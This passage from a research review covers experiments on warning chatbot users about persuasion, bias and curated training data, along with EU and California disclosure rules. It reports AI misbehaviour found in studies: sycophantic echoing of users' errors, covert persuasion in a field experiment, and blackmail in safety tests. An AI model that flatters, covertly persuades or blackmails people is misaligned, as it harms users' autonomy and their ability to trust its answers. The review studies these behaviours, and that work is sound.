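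The content of the warning matters too, but the experiments support only part of the usual explanation that warnings of intent work and warnings of error don't. In the British experiment, disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions did more than disclosing that it was AI, but the experiment didn't test a warning about mistakes. The warning in the American political experiments covered both mistakes and persuasion, so their results can't separate the two. The book experiment is a problem for this explanation, because shoppers knew the chatbot's aim and mostly followed it anyway. Perhaps they had little other basis for choosing. Most people have some view on the minimum wage, but someone facing thousands of unfamiliar novels may have no opinion to rely on, like the recipients in the coin experiment who had seen the jar for only ten seconds.

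Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. In the British experiment, opinions after the conversation had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If opinions varied about as much in the American experiments, the 2-point reduction there would be roughly 0.08 standard deviations, the same size as the effect on people's sense of being in the right that Ibrahim and colleagues couldn't distinguish from chance. The reduction in the British experiment was clearly larger, at about 0.25 standard deviations. Orchinik and Rand asked for opinions before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between people and makes small effects easier to detect. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the two papers may conflict less than their titles imply.

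Changes in trust are a poor indicator of which warnings protected people. In the experiment on personal conflicts, trust fell but influence barely changed, while in the American political experiments, influence fell but trust hardly changed. However, one trust question was about the particular chatbot and the other was about generative AI in general.

### Teaching people how AI goes wrong

Several teams have tried lessons in AI literacy, which take longer than a warning and teach people how AI works and how to use it critically. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), some participants acted as a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating example answers and picking the response that would earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then used a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, asked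 for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels.

The game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the result only just reached statistical significance. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust can't explain the difference, and participants' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire couldn't explain it either. It is debatable how much the game protected people. Refusing to give money to a chatbot with no charitable cause is sensible, but refusing to give to a children's charity isn't obviously a better decision, and the groups were too small to show in which situation the game helped.

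The effect of a warning is easier to see in tasks with right answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Some students first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a brief introduction.

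| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's correct answers | 81% | 63% |
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 56% | 49% |

*Calculated from the results of Puppart and Aru.*

The lesson made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They became clearly more likely to reject correct answers, and although they also accepted fewer wrong ones, that could be chance. The sample of 36 students is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the pattern has appeared elsewhere. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people sorted images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical tended to make them do worse.

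Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a five-minute text, tested by Morrill and Noetel, that made people less likely both to follow wrong AI advice and to reject right advice. They also cite work by Chiang and Yin, who found that warning people that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced their reliance on it in cases where they shouldn't have relied on it. That warning is more useful than "AI makes mistakes" because it helps people know when to be careful. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a similarly selective effect in an Australian trial by Ayre, Taba and colleagues of short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. People became less inclined to ask in riskier situations but no less inclined in safer ones, though these were only intentions.

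Lessons can also change what users type, and so what the AI tells them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people ranked items by how useful they would be in a survival situation, then discussed the ranking with GPT-4o. People who started with a worse ranking got worse advice, because the chatbot tended to repeat their mistakes. Some participants then learned to keep their own opinions out of their questions and to ask for criticism and evidence. Afterwards, the chatbot was less likely to put their wrong items in exactly the same positions, but it still repeated those items about as often. The final rankings were no more accurate than those of people who had learned only general tips for writing prompts.

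A longer, more practical lesson had better results in a French school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils who solved science problems with a chatbot. Two days earlier, 76 of them had attended a two-hour workshop where they practised judging whether an answer did what they needed, and asking again if it didn't. When these pupils used a vague question that the researchers had supplied, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They also got modestly higher marks. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the classes may have differed to begin with.

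None of these studies waited longer than those two days between a warning or lesson and the test, so they don't show whether warned people still held different opinions weeks later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after a conversation and found that about 14% of the AI's original persuasive effect remained. Those people had received no warning, so the result doesn't show whether a warning's benefit would last as long. Participants in the experiments also read a new notice once, just before they needed it, while a regular user would see the same banner every day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to it.

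## Experiments that told users about an AI's training data or values

Most of the warnings in the chatbot experiments described what an AI might do, such as flatter its users or argue for one side. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a notice about what the AI had learned from. It said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party the reader opposed.

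The researchers first asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, including that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. About 93% of people agreed at least moderately with one or more. Each of the 2,144 people in the final sample then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a claim they believed. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

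Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read an even-handed notice saying that AI companies try to reduce bias but that some may remain. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other political side. Republicans read that the data included "significant amounts of left-leaning material" from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, which could bias the model against conservative positions. Democrats read a similar warning about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

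The fourth group read a similar notice that included facts about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party.

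| What people saw first | Fall in agreement with the false claim | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | |
| Some bias may remain | about 1.2 | none detected |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

*Results from DiGiuseppe and Robison. Agreement ran from 0 to 4.*

The even-handed notice changed people's final opinions by 0.017 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.058, so it had no detectable effect. Both notices about the other party clearly worked better. The facts about Altman seem to have added little, since the difference between the last two groups could easily be due to chance.

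As in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the percentages may understate the notices' effect, because some people would have agreed less the second time even without a conversation.

### Resisting an AI that was right

The AI in this experiment argued for the expert consensus, so people who resisted it usually ended up further from the truth. Of those who saw the blank screen, 34.4% gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest notice. Economists can be wrong, and some claims, such as that the government should balance its budget like a household, are partly a matter of values, but it is hard to say that the notice protected people.

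Under the correction formula, readers who adjusted for the lean in the training data made the same mistake as the patient who took 10 points off an honest doctor's figure. The lean might indicate how the model answers on average, but these answers followed a separate instruction to present the economists' view truthfully.

People also seem to have resisted the model's arguments when its stated bias should have made them more convincing. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left. If the model then argues against rent control, it is going against its supposed bias, which should make its argument more credible. DiGiuseppe and Robison accounted for whether a misconception fitted the person's party and found that the notices still reduced persuasion. This suggests that people were rejecting a hostile source rather than correcting for a lean in one direction.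 The evidence is rough, because the researchers had to decide which claims belonged to which party. For instance, they counted worry about trade deficits as going against the Republican position, which is debatable under Trump.

Transcripts of the conversations are consistent with this. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another language model read the transcripts in pairs and pick the more argumentative person. Each transcript was compared about 30 times. People who had read the strongest notice wrote more and argued back more. They showed little sign of losing interest or dismissing the model's points. As in the research on forewarning, resistance took effort, but here people used it to defend a mistaken belief.

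The strongest notice also reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20 standard deviations. If people acted on that reluctance, they would also miss later corrections.

ChatGPT's training data can't lean both ways, so at least one party read a misleading notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison told participants afterwards that research on the direction of any bias was inconclusive. Yet both versions of the notice named kinds of sources that are very probably in the training data of any model trained on the internet. A company that writes its own notice can also mention some sources and leave out others. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise a similar problem with statements of a chatbot's purpose, which depend on what the company chooses to report. They argue that such statements should be binding and open to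 audit.

All of this evidence comes from single conversations in which the model was trying hard to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows that ordinary use is different. In this field experiment, 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, because the subject rarely came up in everyday chats. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. In ordinary use, a notice about training data would therefore usually have much less persuasion to reduce than in the laboratory, but any loss of trust could affect every answer.

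### Two general warnings with different results

The failure of the even-handed notice is puzzling, because the general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested didn't state a direction either, yet it cut political persuasion by about half. The wordings do differ in several other ways.

| | Notice with no detectable effect (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Warning that reduced persuasion (Orchinik and Rand) |
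|---|---|---|
| The AI's answers | Companies design the systems "to provide balanced responses" | Answers "aren't always accurate or balanced" |
| Where bias comes from | "no system can be perfectly neutral on all topics" | Models can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" |
| Deliberate misuse | Not mentioned | Someone can prompt a model "to persuade or manipulate" |
| What bias looks like | Not mentioned | "emphasizing one side of an issue" |
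| What companies do about it | They use "various techniques to reduce potential biases" | Not mentioned |
| Advice to the reader | Treat answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" | None |

The even-handed notice describes bias as a small flaw that remains despite a company's best efforts. This could reasonably reassure readers, especially since the notice opens by saying that the training data represents many viewpoints. Orchinik and Rand warned readers that the AI may be trying to change their minds, and described a tactic to look for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results fit this explanation, since only their notice about the chatbot's aim and instructions reduced persuasion.

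Neither team tested the other's wording, though, and their experiments differed in other ways too. DiGiuseppe and Robison had their model argue for a view that experts share, while Orchinik and Rand had theirs argue about politics, mostly against whatever the person believed. People who are warned may find it easier to resist persuasion when both sides have good arguments.

The results are also closer than they look. Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the change in opinion by about 2 points out of 100. The margin of error around the even-handed notice includes a reduction of up to 0.20 on the five-point agreement scale, or 5 points out of 100, so the notice could have had an effect of the same size without the experiment detecting it. The results do differ as a share of the total shift. Even that upper limit is only about 17% of the shift in the group with no notice, compared with Orchinik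 and Rand's estimate of 48%. The shares differ because the model moved people much further in the economic conversations.

The two experiments also differed in the effect of stating the direction of the AI's bias. Telling people which statement the AI would argue for made no detectable difference in Orchinik and Rand's experiment, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's economic conversations, only the notices that gave a direction worked. Those notices always said that the AI leaned against the reader's own party, so they also identified it with an opponent. If dislike of the opponent caused the effect, it should have been larger among people who were most hostile to the other party, but DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant sign of that. A clearer test would tell some people that the AI leans towards their own party. If they also became more sceptical, they would be responding to the bias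 itself.

### People rarely spot skewed training data

DiGiuseppe and Robison's notices told readers that the training data could make the model biased against their side. Another approach is to show users the data and let them judge. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested this in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, which reports three experiments with 769 people and a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in faces. Participants looked at samples of the photographs used to train it. In one version, the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black, so a system trained on them might learn to treat race as a sign of mood.

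Most participants noticed nothing wrong with this sample. They judged it no more biased than one in which both races appeared equally among happy and unhappy faces, according to Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants began to notice bias only when they saw the system make mistakes, such as misreading Black faces while getting white faces right. Black participants were more likely to see the problem in the data, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

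This is a failure at an early step in the process that leads from notice to better decision. People were shown evidence far simpler than a language model's training data, but most of them didn't connect it to how the system would behave, so someone has to explain the connection.

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, ran experiments with more than 1,500 people who had to decide which models to trust. Telling people outright that a model was biased had more impact than showing them its biased results. People also gave more weight to fairness when they read about it than when they saw it in a bar chart. Together with the face experiments, these results suggest that people respond most to a direct statement of bias, less to examples of it, and least to the data that caused it, although no single experiment has compared all three.

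### Trust that the data did not earn

Information about training data can also make a biased system look better. In Chen and Sundar (2023), *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, 430 people looked at labelled photographs from a similar emotion-reading prototype. Labels are tags, such as "happy" or "sad", that people attach to photographs so that the system can learn from them. Half the participants saw a sample with every label correct, and the others saw one with half the labels wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify four faces. The biased version classified both white faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly.

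People who saw correct labels rated the training data about 3 points more credible on a seven-point scale. The added credibility usually made them think the system was more competent, but not if they had seen it misread the Black faces. Even in the biased version, though, Chen and Sundar estimate that the more credible data raised people's willingness to rely on the system by between 1.4 and 1.8 points. They suggest that participants may have dismissed the two errors as isolated, or taken the data as better evidence than a few results.

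That is a reason to worry about documents that describe only how carefully a company prepared its data. However, everyone in the experiment saw either good labels or very bad ones. Without a comparison group that saw none, it isn't clear whether the good labels raised trust or the bad ones lowered it. Accurate labels are also a valid, though incomplete, reason to trust a system.

Signs of racial diversity have a similar effect. Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, showed 597 people the racial mix of the training photographs, of the people who labelled them, or of both. Diversity in either made people trust the system more and expect it to be fairer. Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* explains that people associate diversity with fairer outcomes. That association is reasonable but unreliable,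 because a diverse set of photographs can still link one race with unhappiness.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, deliberately used accurate information to make a bad model look good. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, but the model's 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive without that comparison.

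Participants saw a model's predictions of whether eight candidates would pass an exam, and made their own judgments. One group saw only each candidate's profile, the prediction and a few basic facts about where the model came from. A second group also saw the model's accuracy. A third saw all of that plus charts comparing the candidate with the training data and short profiles of similar people in it. All the information was true, but the profiles of similar people gave their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid the fact that the model would have predicted that every Black man among them would fail.

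People in the third group agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups, and were more likely to follow it into mistakes. They also trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, which was a higher rate than in either group that saw more information. The study had only 83 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. Of the four ratings of fairness and ethics, only the one about race differed clearly between the groups. Still, people who knew more about the training data were worse at recognising a very simple form of discrimination.

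More information doesn't always have this effect. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people trusted a biased model less when its explanation was more explicit, and that those who understood the model better trusted it less, probably because they saw the bias. Correll and colleagues had left out the information their participants needed about how much the model relied on race and gender. A long, accurate document about training data can still omit the fact that would change a reader's mind.

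### Showing users an AI's values

A company could describe the views its AI expresses instead of the data used to train it. Earlier research had found that AI writing suggestions pull Indian writers towards Western styles. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether 149 people in India and the United States would accept less of an AI's text if they first learned about its values.

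To find values to show, the researchers put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to GPT-4o at least ten times each and displayed its typical answers in a bar chart. It rated family, friends and work as very important and politics as not important at all. It called religion "not very important" but rated the importance of God 7 out of 10, so the answers may not describe a consistent outlook.

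Participants then wrote two short pieces, such as a description of a favourite food and an email asking for two weeks' leave. As they typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept with the Tab key. Gao and colleagues measured reliance as the share of characters in the finished text that came from the AI.

| What people did before writing | Share of the text written by the AI |
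|---|---|
| Answered the values questions themselves | 36% |
| Saw the AI's values | 24% |
| Answered the questions, then saw the AI's values | 30% |
| Answered the questions, then saw their own values beside the AI's | 32% |

*Results from Gao and colleagues.*

Reliance was 20% lower on average in the three groups that saw the AI's values, but only the second group's result was clearly different from the first's. A test across all four groups found no significant difference. The researchers also treated each person's two texts as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is, because someone who relies on the AI in one text will probably rely on it in the other.

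The order of the tasks may also explain part of the gap between the first and second groups. The first group answered 15 questions about their values before writing and the second answered them afterwards, so the chart was not the only difference between them. People who had just worked through a questionnaire might have been more inclined to let the AI do the writing. The two groups that, like the comparison group, answered the questions first showed smaller drops that could be due to chance.

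Even if the chart did reduce reliance, it may not have helped people correct for a bias. Gao and colleagues found that most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, which isn't surprising when the subject is a favourite food. They acknowledge that the chart may not reflect the values in the suggestions at all. People who wrote more of their own text may have done so because the chart reminded them that the AI was not like them.

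Reliance on the AI fell least among people who were shown exactly how their values differed from the AI's, even though this comparison should have helped them most. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may have made the AI seem more like a person, or made complicated values look too simple. Among everyone who saw the AI's values, those who disagreed with it more used less of its text, mainly when they disagreed on social questions. This is consistent with people discounting an AI more the further its views are from their own. But people with unusual values may also prefer their own words for other reasons, and the experiment didn't measure whether the text people kept was less slanted than the text they rejected.

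## Telling users that training text about AI was curated

A chart of an assistant's values doesn't show where those values came from. Developers publish some information about their models' training data, but most of it is too general for readers to tell whether anyone selected or added text about AI.

The clearest statement is on Anthropic's research blog, where Kutasov and colleagues describe their stories about well-behaved AIs. The documents released with new models are much vaguer. The training-data section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists web pages, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". It mentions filtering but doesn't describe the subject of the synthetic text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that unreleased Anthropic models produced some of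 the synthetic data, but also omits its subject. Opus 5 was probably still trained on documents about AI, because Kutasov and colleagues had written in May 2026 that Anthropic aligns Claude partly by training it on documents based on its constitution.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It adds that specialised models produced synthetic data for "targeted training objectives", and lists safety among the uses. It doesn't mention text about AI. A company could use the same wording whether it had removed only computer viruses or every criticism of AI.

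All of these are web pages or PDFs, and OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page. Someone who asks ChatGPT how dangerous AI is would have to know that they exist and leave the conversation to find them.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

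The summary must cover every stage of training, including the later stages that shape an assistant's behaviour. A developer that added AI-written stories about AI must therefore disclose that it used synthetic data and give some information about the models that wrote them. It doesn't have to disclose what the stories are about, how many there are or why it added them. The Commission kept "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential to protect trade secrets.

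In answer to one question, a developer that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts". If it had filtered out most discussion of AI, it might have to mention that, but a phrase such as "safety filtering" might well be enough.

Developers also report the amount of text in one of three broad bands, the highest of which is more than 10 trillion tokens. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour. That is less than one part in 700,000 of the text Anthropic reports for Opus 5, so readers could easily overlook an addition that mattered, even in an exact breakdown by volume.

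The AI Act's labelling duties don't cover how a model was trained. Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It also requires labels on AI-generated content, according to Stanford HAI.

California's training-data transparency act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires more on some points. Its amended text appears in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Developers must state whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified their datasets, and why. They must also state whether they used synthetic data, but explaining why is optional.

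| | EU training summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing text about AI | General approach to selecting from large public datasets | Whether the developer modified the data, and why |
| Adding AI-written text about AI | That it used synthetic data, and which models produced it | That it used synthetic data; the reason is optional |
| The subject of the added text | Not required | Not specifically required |
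| Any effect on the assistant's answers | Not required | Not required |
| Where users can find it | The provider's website and wherever it distributes the model | The developer's website |

California law is therefore stricter about removing text than about adding it. This doesn't fit the evidence well, because Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples changed models' behaviour much more than filtering did.

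Companies have also answered California's questions loosely. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, points out that Anthropic gave the size of its datasets as "billions of tokens", which is probably at least thousands of times too low. A detection tool Johnston used classified the whole document as AI-written. The disclosures by OpenAI and xAI were similarly vague, and Anthropic's was the longest of the three.

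xAI is challenging the act as a violation of free speech and other constitutional rights. In March a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling later in the year.

### Four possible notices

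A notice in the chat could be vague or specific, and it could come from the developer or someone else. The experiments on warnings didn't test any of the notices below, so the predictions are inferences from the nearest evidence.

| Notice | Example wording | Predicted effect (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | "We curated the text from which this assistant learned about AI." | Little or none, perhaps slightly more trust |
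| Directional | "We used fewer texts showing dangerous AI and more showing AI behaving well." | Reassuring answers lose some influence, whether or not they are accurate |
| Measured | The directional notice, plus "This lowered its estimates of AI risk by 3 percentage points on average." | The best chance of a roughly correct adjustment, but probably too small |
| Independent | The measured notice, issued by an outside body that ran the tests | Much the same, but more believable, especially if the tests found no slant |

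*The figure of 3 points is invented.*

The "curated" notice might not sound like a warning, because the word suggests care and good taste, as in a museum's collection. People trusted the system more when Chen and Sundar showed them well-labelled training data. DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice, which said that some bias might remain, had no detectable effect on persuasion. The "curated" notice might work better if it also mentioned that the company earns money from AI, because Orchinik and Rand's more effective warning said that models can have motives other than accuracy.

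A notice that says which way the training text was slanted should have more effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, telling people that the training data favoured the other political party cut persuasion by about a quarter. A notice about AI text would probably reduce it by less, because it doesn't link the assistant to a political opponent.

Disclosure should also make alarming answers more convincing. An assistant that was trained mostly on cheerful stories about AI and still calls AI dangerous is arguing against its expected bias, like the paid doctor who advises against a scan. Participants in Sah and Feiler's experiments gave advisers credit for that, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants seem to have resisted the model even when it argued against its supposed bias. Disclosure is therefore more likely to slightly reduce trust in everything the assistant says about AI than to make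 users correct neatly in one direction.

A model's answers may not lean the same way as its training text either. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one copy of a model similar in size to o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three further in reasoning, but not in safety.

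On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. The choice of training documents made little difference in most tests based on ordinary conversations. The copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples on one benchmark of concern for human well-being, but worse in a blackmail test. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI might make the issue more salient to a model and good behaviour easier to learn later.

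These results concern behaviour, and the researchers describe them as preliminary. But they show that a user can't safely assume that more stories about good AI will lead to better behaviour, let alone to more reassuring opinions. The amount of text is a poor guide too, since these documents came to about 340 million tokens, compared with 14 million in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment.

A measured notice avoids this guesswork because it reports the answers themselves. To write one, the developer would train two versions of the model that differed only in their training text about AI and ask both the same questions. The average difference between their answers would estimate B in the correction formula. Users would probably still correct too little and may mostly ignore the number. In one of Sah and colleagues' experiments, people lost about as much trust in a doctor with a small conflict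 of interest as in one with a large conflict.

A more basic problem is that the uncurated model may be wrong. If public writing about AI is too gloomy, that model may exaggerate the danger, and a user who adds 3 points to the curated model's estimate would restore that exaggeration. A measured notice shows what curation changed, but it can show bias only on questions with known answers, and nobody knows the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

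The measurement would be more credible if an outside body made it, because the company has an interest in reporting a small slant. In the dice experiments, a note from someone other than the adviser also eased the pressure to comply, but that advantage probably won't matter much with a chatbot. The outside body would need both versions of the model, which usually only the developer can supply, and a commercial laboratory might not want to pay for a full second training run.

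### How a chatbot differs from a paid adviser

Unlike the advisers in the dice and ferry experiments, a chatbot doesn't lose a bonus when someone refuses its advice, and users can close the window without insulting anyone. Disclosure is therefore unlikely to pressure many of them into accepting its answers. The expertise cue is a more realistic worry, because it doesn't depend on meeting the adviser.

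Adding a banner also doesn't make a model inflate its answers, so the simple correction formula fits this case better than it fit the coin experiment, where advisers changed their advice after disclosure by more than recipients adjusted for.

Disclosure seemed to restrain advisers who could be caught misleading someone. That safeguard is missing when the slant comes from training text, because the slant isn't a deliberate lie and a user can't detect it in a defensible estimate near the low end of a wide range. The developer could still be caught misreporting the measured slant, which is another reason to prefer a notice that states it as a number.

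The most serious difference is that curation may change how an assistant behaves without changing its opinions. If so, B is zero for questions about AI risk, and a user who adjusts a good answer because of the notice makes it worse.

The evidence on this point is mixed. OpenAI's researchers asked their models 150 questions about goals, behaviour and preferences, and the copies trained on good and bad examples scored similarly. But Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Neither result settles whether training documents affect a model's view of how dangerous AI is in general.

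Most of the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were also arguing hard to change someone's mind. A slant from curated text would probably be milder, and it might appear in a passing remark rather than an argument. Users would be less likely to notice it, although there would also be less of it to resist.

### Would a safety motive reassure people?

A developer would probably want to explain why it had curated the text. Making the assistant safer is a good reason, and Anthropic's published results support it. The explanation would probably raise trust, since people judge an adviser's character as well as the advice. Sah and Feiler found that recipients trusted an adviser more when they learned that researchers had assigned the adviser's bonus and the adviser had no say in it.

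Some of that extra trust would be justified. If the training worked, the assistant is less likely to blackmail or deceive someone. But that doesn't make it a better judge of AI risk, and the same training might make it a worse one. After reading the notice, a user could sensibly trust the assistant more with their email but trust its opinion of AI companies a little less. People may not separate these two kinds of trust, so a test would need to measure each.

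A user who has never worried about AI also learns from the explanation that the company that made the assistant thought it might misbehave without special training. This could make the user more concerned before the assistant has answered anything. A researcher who saw the change might wrongly conclude that the user had corrected for a reassuring slant.

### Worried and unworried users

People who are already worried about AI might respond differently from people who aren't, and the correction formula shows how an undirected notice could move their estimates apart. Suppose one user puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and another at 3%, and the assistant tells both that it is 10%. With the weights from the blood-pressure example, their estimates would be as follows.

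| | Worried user | Unworried user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| After the answer, with no notice | 14% | 8.6% | 5.4 points |
| With an undirected notice | 21.1% | 6.1% | 15 points |
| With a notice that the answer is exactly 3 points too low | 16.4% | 11% | 5.4 points |

*Illustrative calculations, with a weight of 0.80 on the answer in every row except the undirected notice, where it is 0.44.*

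The undirected notice nearly triples the gap, because each user relies more on their own starting guess. The notice with an exact figure raises both estimates and leaves the gap unchanged. Real people won't follow the formula closely, and if they ignored a "curated" notice, it wouldn't widen the gap.

A notice that states the direction of a slant but not its size may affect users unevenly. It gives users who are worried about AI a reason to dismiss a reassuring answer they already disliked. Unworried users agree with the answer and have little motive to look for its flaws, even though they are the ones a reassuring slant would leave complacent. Research on forewarning supports this prediction, since people who were warned tended to defend the position they already held.

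The prediction that users worried about AI would discount more is reasonable but weakly supported. Lin and Zhang found that people with more negative attitudes to AI marked down true posts more when the posts had an AI label. But DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't find that hostility to the other party significantly changed the effect of their notices.

### Could disclosure encourage more curation?

Once a developer has told users that it curated the training text, moral licensing might make it feel free to adjust that text as much as it likes. But many people work on curation, and the person who writes the notice may never speak to the person who chooses the documents.

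Developers already have other reasons to curate more. A forum post, *Frontier AI shops should be filtering and generating AI*, urges leading labs to generate millions of stories and other documents about aligned AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes beyond text about AI and recommends "intentional inclusion of good data that fosters human thriving", including prosocial discussion and knowledge from different cultures. Companies that find these arguments convincing will probably act on them whether or not they tell users.

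More curation benefits users if it makes assistants safer and leaves their answers accurate. But a company might also use it to make its products look better, and a vague notice does almost nothing to prevent that. "We curated the text" remains true whether the company added one story or removed every critical article. If the notice included a measurement of the slant, the number would rise as the slant grew, and the company would have to explain the increase to journalists and customers.

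In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, advisers often turned down a conflict of interest when they had to disclose it. A company might likewise drop a training-text filter that it would be embarrassed to describe, but only if the notice had to be specific enough to cause embarrassment.

*Designing Loyalty*, a brief published by Stanford HAI in August 2026, calls for a legal duty of loyalty on companies that develop and deploy AI agents. Under such a duty, a company presumably couldn't excuse disloyal advice just by disclosing it in advance.

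### An experiment that would measure protection

A test of these notices needs questions with established answers that few people know. Published safety tests could supply them. For example, researchers could ask participants how often a model resorted to blackmail in Kutasov and colleagues' tests before it was trained on the constitution documents and stories (65%). Participants would give an estimate, read the assistant's answer with a short explanation, ask one follow-up question if they wished, and then give a final estimate. More accurate estimates would earn more money.

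The notice should be true, so researchers could further train an open model on reports of such tests, after removing some reports of bad behaviour and adding some of good behaviour. They would also train a second copy on the full set of reports to measure how much the selection had changed the answers. From the first copy's output, they could pick equal numbers of accurate answers and answers that were about 20 points too low. Every participant would see both kinds in random order.

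This mix matters because a blanket correction can't reduce the average error. The average slant is 10 points, so someone who adds 10 to every answer is off by 10 each time. Adding nothing gives the same average error, because half the answers are exactly right and the other half are off by 20. The blanket correction avoids the largest errors, but to reduce the average, people have to work out which answers to doubt. A careful reader might notice that an explanation covers only the mildest tests and use the follow-up question to ask about the others.

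Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. Four groups would each see one of the notices in the table, and the fifth would see none. An outside laboratory would have to run the measurement for the independent notice. Half the people who saw a directional, measured or independent notice could also read that the developer had acted for safety reasons.

The change in error on each kind of answer would measure discernment. A notice protects people overall only if the errors it prevents on slanted answers outweigh those it causes on accurate ones. Researchers should also:

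- ask beforehand how worried people are about AI, so that they can compare worried and unworried participants;
- ask separately whether people trust the assistant to behave well and whether they trust what it says about AI;
- let people spend a little of their payment to see the original test result, which shows whether a notice leads them to check the right answers;
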